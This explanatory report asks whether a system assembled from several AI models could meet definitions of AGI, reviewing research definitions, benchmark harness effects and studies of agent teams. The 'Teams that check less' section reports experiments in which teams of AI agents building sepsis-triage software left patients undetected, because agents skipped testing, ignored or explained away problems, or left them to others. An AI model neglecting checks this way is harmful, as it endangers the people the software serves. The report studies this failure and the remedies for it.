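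A checker that caught and fixed two of every three mistakes would raise the reliability of each step from 97% to 99%. Liao and colleagues recommend checking after long chains of steps and before critical decisions. They accept that systems of several agents often fail, but blame poor design rather than the idea of combining agents.

### What the decision depends on

At 99% reliability, the invented system is AGI if the person deciding counts only digital work, takes "most" to mean more than half, compares the system with ordinary workers and accepts that a system that takes assignments is highly autonomous. Changing any one of these choices could reverse the answer. Both readings of "systems" give the same answer, because a single system outperforms people at all 45 units.

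The Charter's text therefore allows a system assembled from existing models, although assembly can still be an obstacle in practice if the router loses more jobs than the added breadth gains. A new model would face the same questions about which work and which people count. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the public evidence did not yet show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Anyone who declared an assembled system to be AGI would need evidence that the system did so.

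Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra launch, and the Charter lets OpenAI decide what counts as AGI after seeing what a system can do. OpenAI has a reason to be lenient about its own system and strict about a competitor's, because a competitor close to AGI could trigger its commitment to stop competing and start assisting. OpenAI could remove much of this discretion by publishing in advance which jobs it counts, which people it will compare a system with, and what share of the work the system must do better than them.

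## Do researchers count a system of several models as one general intelligence?

Most of the main research definitions allow a system of several models to count as one general intelligence, because they are based on what a system can do, regardless of how many parts it has. These definitions are still hard to meet by joining models. Several require a system to learn new skills and remember them, and adding another model to a group that can't do this won't give it that ability. Some researchers also deny that a collection of separate skills, however large, is intelligence.

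### Definitions that score behaviour

Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. They reviewed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

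Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game of chess or a simulated stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can simulate the environment, so more complicated environments have a higher K. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit. Σ adds up the weighted rewards for every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited.

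Suppose there were only two environments, with K values of 2 and 4 and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Model A earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one, and scores about 0.21. Model B earns 0.4 and 0.9, and scores about 0.16. A router that always picked the better model would earn 0.8 and 0.9 and score about 0.26, more than either model alone.

A single new model that earned the same rewards would also score 0.26, because the formula doesn't depend on what is inside the agent. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter write that the definition "places no restrictions on the internal workings of the agent". The agent only has to receive observations and rewards and produce some output. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as planning and reasoning, but don't require any particular ones.

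Nobody can use the formula to test a real product, because there is no general method for calculating K. The result also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", the evaluator uses to measure program length. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, notes that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal.

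*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the weights heavily favour the simplest problems. The same reward counts about a quadrillion times less in an environment that needs a program 50 bits longer. A company that added models for tax law and for reading X-rays would make its system much more useful but hardly change its score.

Legg and Hutter have since used a more practical standard in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It sets the bar for ASI this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. It also says that one ASI might consist of millions of instances working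 in parallel, so it evidently doesn't disqualify a system for having many parts.

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, takes a similar approach and divides AGI into five levels. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and chose to judge AGI by its capabilities, whatever processes produce them. They measure performance and generality separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list the thresholds for the three middle levels. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th.

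If five narrow models each beat the median skilled adult at 12 tasks on a 100-task test, and none can do the others' tasks, a router that always picks the right model would combine them into a system that beats the median at 60 tasks, a majority. Morris and colleagues would have no reason to object that the system contains five models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised them for classing every system as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of generality instead. This scale suits assembled systems better because each extra model adds some breadth.

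But covering 60 tasks might not be enough to make a system general. In a table adapted from "Levels of AGI", *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes "general" as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Five models that each excel at 12 tasks but can't learn new ones would not meet that description.

### Chollet's definition

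In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. An evaluator must account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has encountered. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough knowledge or practice.

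Suppose a country adopts a new tax code, and two systems each get 90% of returns right. Accountants spent months writing 2,000 rules into the first system's harness, while the second received the text of the law and ten worked examples. The systems are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He writes that unlimited priors let developers "buy" any level of performance on a task without making the system better at generalising.

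Some parts of a harness don't count against the system, because Chollet separates knowledge about the world from strategies for learning and treats those strategies as part of intelligence. If a lead agent tries different models on an unfamiliar problem and gets better at choosing between them, it is showing the ability he wants to measure. A rule that sends Japanese contracts to model B is prior knowledge if an engineer wrote it. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the developers put into the system, but not how many networks it contains.

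Chollet also writes that groups of people such as markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, since they achieve goals flexibly in many environments. He thinks people refuse to call them intelligent only because they are not enough like humans. He adds that pooling people over time, or giving them external resources, makes them more general, though only incrementally. Since he sees general intelligence as a spectrum, an assembled system could become more general without crossing any particular threshold.

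### Definitions that test each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities separately, because a total score can hide a complete lack of one. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system needs 100% to be AGI.

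Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so a perfect router between them would still score 57%. Adding a specialist with full marks for vision and hearing would raise the total to 67%. But both GPT models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and no combination of models that all score zero there can exceed 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system scoring 90% without this ability would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

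They also object to "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to make up for a missing ability. For example, a harness can put months of correspondence into every prompt because the model doesn't remember any of it. This is expensive, and stops working when a task depends on more history than fits in the prompt. Developers can likewise give a model a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably, but search doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experience.

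In one of their sample questions for long-term memory, Hendrycks and colleagues ask the system to name a person it met yesterday. A harness could pass by saving the name in a file and adding it to today's prompt. They would probably call this a contortion, but they don't object to separate parts as such. They suggest long-term memory could be a module, as long as it keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

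The difference matters more for remembering skills than for remembering names. Someone who has prepared 1,000 tax returns has learned to notice when something looks odd, often without being able to explain how. A file of notes helps an agent only if it contains the right lesson and the harness finds it at the right moment. But if a system with notes answered every memory question correctly for a year, it would make more sense to say that it stored memories differently from people than to say that it had no memory.

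*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging claims of AGI, finds that this kind of definition leaves decisions to the evaluator, including the conditions for memory tests, the weight of each ability, and whether performing well when prompted is enough. Two careful evaluators could therefore differ by ten points on the same assembled system because only one of them accepted its notes as memory.

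Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), deals with this problem more directly by recommending tests of the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

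Under the framework, evaluators would give private tests of every faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of adults the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't set a total score that counts as AGI, but they write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. A system assembled from several models would therefore have to do at least as well as people in every faculty.

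They give practical reasons for testing whole systems. Companies often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs. They also point out that the human brain has modules with different functions. But they admit that testing the whole system makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If the system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory.

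Their remedy is to give human participants the same tools as the system. This works well for calculators and search engines, but is harder to apply when the tool is another model. If an assembled system uses a separate model for medical questions, evaluators could treat that model as part of the system, or as a tool that the human participants should also have. In the second case, it would be much harder for the system to outperform them.

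The same product can meet some of these definitions but not others. Suppose a company combines three models with fixed weights, a router and a file of notes. The system beats the median skilled adult at 60% of non-physical tasks but doesn't improve with practice.

| Definition | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | A higher score than any of the three models if the router is good, but no pass mark for AGI |
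| "Levels of AGI" | "Competent" on most tasks, but unable to learn new skills |
| Chollet | A low score, especially if engineers wrote task knowledge into the harness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90%, unless the evaluator accepts the notes as long-term memory |
| Burnell and colleagues | Below most people at learning, so less general than human intelligence |

### The case for general intelligence in a group

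Drexler made an early case for collective AI in 2019, in a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. The general ability would belong to the whole collection, in which one service might translate a contract, another check it against local law, and a third calculate the tax due.

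In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis. They first observe that agents have different strengths. Harnesses increase these differences. For example, a harness built around the steps of a tax return makes an agent better at tax and often worse at other work. Prices also increase them, because few companies want to pay for the most capable model to sort their invoices, which creates a market for cheaper specialists.

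The second step is delegation. In the paper's example, a lead agent has to produce a financial report that no single agent could write. It assigns one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends. The lead agent then summarises the results. If a task doesn't suit any agent, the group can divide it further or restate it so that one can handle it.

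Agents also need a way to find and communicate with one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may be as important as improvements in the agents themselves. With such protocols, the group might not need a lead agent, because agents could borrow or buy one another's skills directly.

The last step depends on cost. Companies that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise, which lowered their measured productivity before it rose, and the same may happen with agents. If shared standards make it very cheap to connect agents, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it. It could also become general suddenly, if someone introduces a lead agent that is much better at dividing up work.

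A patchwork AGI might therefore appear without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, and that does so across enough kinds of thinking to qualify as general. The agents that write the financial report meet the first condition but not the second.

This is still a hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues, one of whom is also in Tomašev's group, write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial. Many of the "specialists" are the same general model with different instructions, and the group gains mostly from working in parallel. A hundred copies of a model can read 100 contracts at once, but they will probably all misread the same clauses. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can become more intelligent than one of them.

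### The formal argument

Liao and colleagues try to prove mathematically that specialists have an advantage. They start from the compromise that a single model makes between tasks, which they call the "Average Trap". In simplified form, the compromise adds this much to the model's error:

extra error = Σ ½ × α × H × (distance from the best setting)²

Each kind of task contributes one term to the sum. α is that kind's share of all tasks, and H measures how quickly errors grow as the model's weights move away from the best setting for that kind of task.

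Suppose a hypothetical model has one weight and handles two equally common kinds of task, translation and arithmetic. The best setting for the weight is 0 for translation and 1 for arithmetic, and H is 2 for translation and 6 for arithmetic. The best compromise is 0.75, which is closer to the arithmetic setting because errors grow faster there. The extra error is about 0.28 for translation and 0.09 for arithmetic, or 0.375 in total. Two specialist models with a perfect router would have no extra error.

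Real language models are much less constrained than this. They have billions of weights, and the prompt usually makes clear whether the task is translation or arithmetic, so one setting of the weights may serve both tasks well, in which case the extra error disappears. The proof rules this out by assuming that different tasks have different best settings, and that errors grow in every direction away from each one. It shows that a model has extra error under those conditions, but not that the extra error is large for existing models.

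Dividing the work among more specialists can also increase the error if it doesn't make each part much simpler. The paper's formula for the error of K specialists is K × N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the number of ways each specialist's inputs can vary. With a million training examples, two specialists with d = 10 have an error of about 0.50, and five with d = 5 have an error of about 0.32. If 20 specialists only bring d down to 4, the error rises to about 0.63, not counting any mistakes by the router.

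Liao and colleagues also compare their systems with "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router sends each input to specialised sub-networks inside a single model. If a mixture of experts can count as one intelligence, having a router is a poor reason to reject an assembled system. A better reason is that developers usually train the parts of an assembled system separately, whereas they train a mixture's experts and router together.

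Even a perfect proof would only establish that groups perform better. It wouldn't persuade someone who thinks intelligence requires more than good performance.

### Is a list of skills enough?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that accumulating skills is different from becoming intelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) summarises their view before disagreeing with it. They think intelligence means doing "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, under which the strength of gravity, electric forces or sound falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Someone who understands the law can recognise it in a new field, while a system with a separate module for each field needs another module. They compare language models to "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

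Kilov replies that human experts are much more like these calculators than we tend to think. In one experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The answer is to aim weak rays from several directions, but only three of 15 people found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. Kilov also cites studies in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and chess experts lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random.

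One of Kilov's examples is Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 a month later, when both players could use computers. Kilov concludes that much of Kasparov's advantage came from calculation and recognising patterns, which a machine could supply. He argues that if we call this kind of expertise intelligent in people, we should also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, meaning a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

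The tumour experiment supports Kilov less than it first seems to. When researchers told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one version, and 76% found a full or partial solution in another. People often fail to notice an analogy, but many can use it once someone points it out. A module that shares no concepts with the others couldn't use it even then. A radiologist who is bad at finding Waldo may also be able to retrain as an accountant, but a module for reading X-rays can't retrain itself. Kilov makes a good case that experts rely heavily on specialised skills, but general intelligence also includes the ability to acquire them.

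Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, however, direct this objection at individual language models, and Kilov agrees that these already work largely through specialised patterns. Anyone who rejects a system of five models because it is only a list of skills would probably have to reject each model for the same reason.

### Gaps that no member can fill

Another objection is that a system can't do what none of its models can do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. If no model in a system can learn from experience, making the system better at mathematics won't make up for that.

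The financial report shows that the objection is too broad. None of the agents could produce the report alone, but together their searching, reading, calculating and writing were enough. The objection is stronger for basic abilities. If no model can process sound, dividing up the work won't help the group tell from a recording whether a patient's cough is dry. Even then, an engineer might get round this by turning the recording into an image that a vision model can analyse. It is often hard to know in advance whether a gap is permanent.

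Tomašev and colleagues also allow a patchwork AGI to delegate narrow expert tasks and physical work to people, and say that it would then meet the definition in a weaker sense. The agents would still have to set the objectives and coordinate the work. Without this condition, almost any software could pass a test of general intelligence if enough people did the difficult parts. An evaluator would need to record what the agents and the people each did, including any help from engineers when the agents got stuck.

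### Shared memory and learning

The most serious current gap is long-term learning. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, planning and tasks that need very long prompts among the clear practical limitations of today's models. But models can learn temporarily from a prompt. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* describes a test in which two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, redefined the minus sign as a plus. Every leading model in the test then answered 11 for 8 − 3.

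Because its weights stay the same, a model loses the new rule when the examples are no longer in its prompt. In an assembled system, the other models never had the rule. Suppose a client tells the agent preparing her tax return that she stopped renting out her flat in March. If the agent that checks the return isn't told, it may "correct" the rental income to a full year's, making the return wrong even though the two agents together had all the information they needed.

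The paper's solution is a layer of software above the models. It includes a shared memory that records conclusions, the reasons for them and any contradictions, and can reverse earlier decisions. Further software checks the reasoning and determines when the system should answer, revise its answer or decline to give one. The paper compares these functions with working memory and self-monitoring in the brain. Such a layer could prevent the mistake with the flat, but the system would be learning in Chollet's sense only if the stored experience also helped it master new tasks more quickly.

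Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can store and replay one another's experiences, and that copies of the same model can also share changes to their weights. Different models can't normally share weight changes, because a change that improves one network has no clear meaning in a network with a different structure. Anyone assembling a system therefore faces a trade-off between the breadth that different models add and the much greater ease with which identical models share what they learn.

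### Firms and brains

Defenders of collective intelligence often compare it to a company. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone, and we readily say that the company designed it. Tomašev and colleagues draw on philosophers who think organisations can have beliefs and goals distinct from their members'. They also expect groups of AI agents to coordinate better than people in some ways, because agents can exchange information very quickly and a lead agent can communicate with every member directly.

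But the employees of a company are already general intelligences. They can interpret a vague instruction, notice a colleague's mistake, and take over the job of someone who leaves. So companies show that general intelligences can form a more capable group, not that narrow systems can form a general one. Existing language models are somewhere in between, since they are much broader than a chess program but can't learn a new job over several months as an employee does.

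The brain is a better comparison, because no single region of it is generally intelligent. It shows that a general intelligence can consist of specialised parts, which is all Burnell and colleagues use it to support. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular set of language models would form one. The regions of a brain develop together and exchange signals constantly, while companies usually train models separately and connect them with text. If a vision model describes an X-ray in 200 words and leaves out a faint shadow, the model making the diagnosis has no access to it. Engineers can fix this case by also passing on the image, but they have to know which information matters to decide what to pass on.

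## How do assembled systems perform in tests?

The software around a model can raise its score on a test by more than 30 percentage points. Teams of agents can beat single agents on work that splits into separate parts, but they do worse on work where each step depends on the one before. None of the best-known tests measures whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", the standard OpenAI's Charter sets for AGI.

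Most of these tests use a single model or several copies of one, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that combine different models.

### How much the harness changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In one game, some controls rotate coloured parts and others lengthen or shorten them. The player has to discover this by trying the controls, and also has to work out the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games therefore test how quickly a player learns, which is broadly in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence.

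ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 20 actions, a player who completes the level in 40 scores lower because she is less efficient. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%. One reason the average is below 100% is that the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete it.

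ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The first gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. The second uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's private reasoning between requests and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Shared harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
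|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. This makes little difference, because Astra scored 98.6% in the second harness at maximum effort. More surprisingly, Astra did far better in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" (bottom row) than in the first at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less in the second harness, at about $17,000 against $26,000 in the first.

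OpenAI had found the reason in July, when it investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at the games. The shared harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

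The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing "the AGI era" on the strength of the higher score, 99.9%. The article is right that this is not the score of the model alone, but the same is true of the lower score, 62.7%, because both runs used a harness. The higher score is the better guide to what OpenAI's products can do, because customers get the same memory features. It also gives a fairer comparison with people, who didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the shared harness.

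Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the two settings gave the model any knowledge of the games. The harness let the model keep what it had learned on its own. This matters because Chollet's definition gives a system little credit for skills that engineers built in.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

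In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while an employee often has to decide what the goal should be and may not find out for months whether she chose well.

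Harnesses had already become important in an earlier version of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop", software that repeatedly improves a program for a single puzzle, as the defining theme of that year's competition. The AI critic Gary Marcus sees a similar pattern in programming. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that much of the progress in early 2026 probably came from harnesses, code interpreters and checking tools rather than from larger models. He doesn't separate their effects experimentally, but the results for Sol and Astra make his claim more plausible.

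The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were so large partly because the shared harness did not preserve the models' reasoning, which they were trained to use. A product that already preserves its model's reasoning can't get the same gain, so these results don't show that a company could reach AGI by writing better software around its existing models.

Combining models from different companies could even lose some of this performance. ARC Prize couldn't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's software preserved, and a competitor's model probably couldn't use it either. The models would have to pass each other written notes. Those conditions are closer to the ones under which Astra scored 62.7%.

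### When teams of agents beat one agent

Many comparisons between teams of agents and single agents are unfair because the team has different instructions, better tools or more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept these the same for both. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, workplace tasks, software engineering and command-line work.

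The tests compared each single agent with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and software combined their results. "Centralised" teams had a lead agent, "decentralised" teams had direct messaging between agents, and "hybrid" teams had both.

| Task | Kind of team | Change compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
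| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent completed 40% of the tasks, a gain of 80.8% would bring a team to about 72%, and a loss of 70% would leave it with 12%.

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are fairly independent. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts, and neither has to wait for the other. Planning suits a team less well because each step changes what is possible next. Suppose a player needs wood for a table and a ladder but has enough for only one. If one agent uses the wood for the table while another is still planning the ladder, the second plan becomes useless. A single agent would have the whole history available and would be less likely to make this mistake.

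Teams of agents also have to use some of their computing budget to communicate. Kim and colleagues found that this reduced performance most on tasks with many tools, such as a business process that used 16 of them, because each agent had too little of the budget left to use the tools well. Messages also leave out information. Kim and colleagues cite research that found agents' versions of the situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

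A lead agent helps to contain errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified errors in the agents' working by a factor of 17.2, while centralised teams amplified them by 4.4 because the lead agent checked results before combining them. This supports the idea that an assembled system needs a checker, although centralised teams still amplified errors.

The most important finding for AGI is that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. A system that outperforms professionals usually has to succeed much more often than that, so adding agents tends to stop helping well before a system is good enough to count as AGI. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results. The model did, however, correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the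 configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it.

Two features of the design make it a hard test for assembled systems. A team had to share the budget of a single agent, but a company that wanted to declare AGI could pay for as many agents as it liked. Kim and colleagues also varied how the agents worked together and how capable the models were, but didn't match models with different specialities to different jobs. Their comparison therefore wasn't designed to measure the main benefit of assembling a system, which is that one model may be good at something another is bad at.

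Teams of agents look better on simpler tests. When each agent only has to answer a question once, the agents can vote, and their mistakes partly cancel out. In earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite, a team of five scored 89% on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises. Most jobs are more like the longer tasks, in which an early mistake affects everything that follows.

### Teams that check less

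A team can also do worse because each agent leaves safety to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

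No agent could meet both goals, so each had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 people costs $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

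| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, than with a single agent. An agent assigned to load patient records might do it perfectly but never run the whole program. Others saw the problem but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

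Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment alone can't prove that these activities caused the difference, because teams that test their software may also differ from other teams in other ways. But an experiment also supported this explanation. When the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, teams caught about 26 points more cases than ordinary teams.

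Combining this safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements worked best. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. An engineer who adds a checking model to an assembled system therefore can't assume that it will catch the mistakes that matter. The checker also needs to know what the whole system is for and have the authority to change that system.

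The results were different on a second task, in which agents built software to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, and a lack of checking explained much less of the difference. So a company can't assume that a team tested on one job will behave the same way on another, which makes it harder to show that a system is good at most jobs.

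These experiments measure which goal a team chooses more than how skilled it is. A team that treats fewer patients also spends less money, so an employer who cared only about cost might prefer it. The experiments also cover only Claude models, and teams that include other models might behave differently. The failure still matters for the Charter's definition, because a "highly autonomous" system may not have a person nearby to notice that nobody has run the final test.

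### How much paid work agents can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they should complete successfully half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, and agents usually finish much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

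METR also tests models in harnesses. Before the main test, it tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, then chooses a suitable harness and adjusts it. Its time horizon therefore measures a model with reasonably good software around it, so it is more useful for judging a system than a test of the bare model would be.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon 1,000 times shorter in some other occupation would be less than two minutes. The experts METR hires also come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same software for five years would often be much quicker.

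A model that succeeds half the time overall can fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again might help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always failed, where a second model with different strengths would be most useful.

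In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original tasks were too unlike real work to reveal much about automation. He cites METR's own list of differences: software could score every answer, agents never had to cooperate or compete with other agents, resources were rarely scarce, and few mistakes did lasting damage. A lawyer who sends a contract to the wrong client, by contrast, can't undo it. Witkin goes too far when he writes that we learn "almost nothing" from the test about replacing workers, since much programming has checkable answers, but his criticism applies strongly to jobs that depend on judgement or dealing with people.

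As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model to program by automatically rewarding code that works, but rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

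OpenAI has measured how well agents do the work its own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration*, it estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These tasks are real paid work and include the vague instructions and broken tools that test designers usually remove.

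Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those for starting the training and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from the same research: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Rates varied this much even within the work of one company's research staff, so a single average for "most work" would hide large differences.

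Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement in the agents' success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers stopped delegating tasks the agents were bound to fail, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate.

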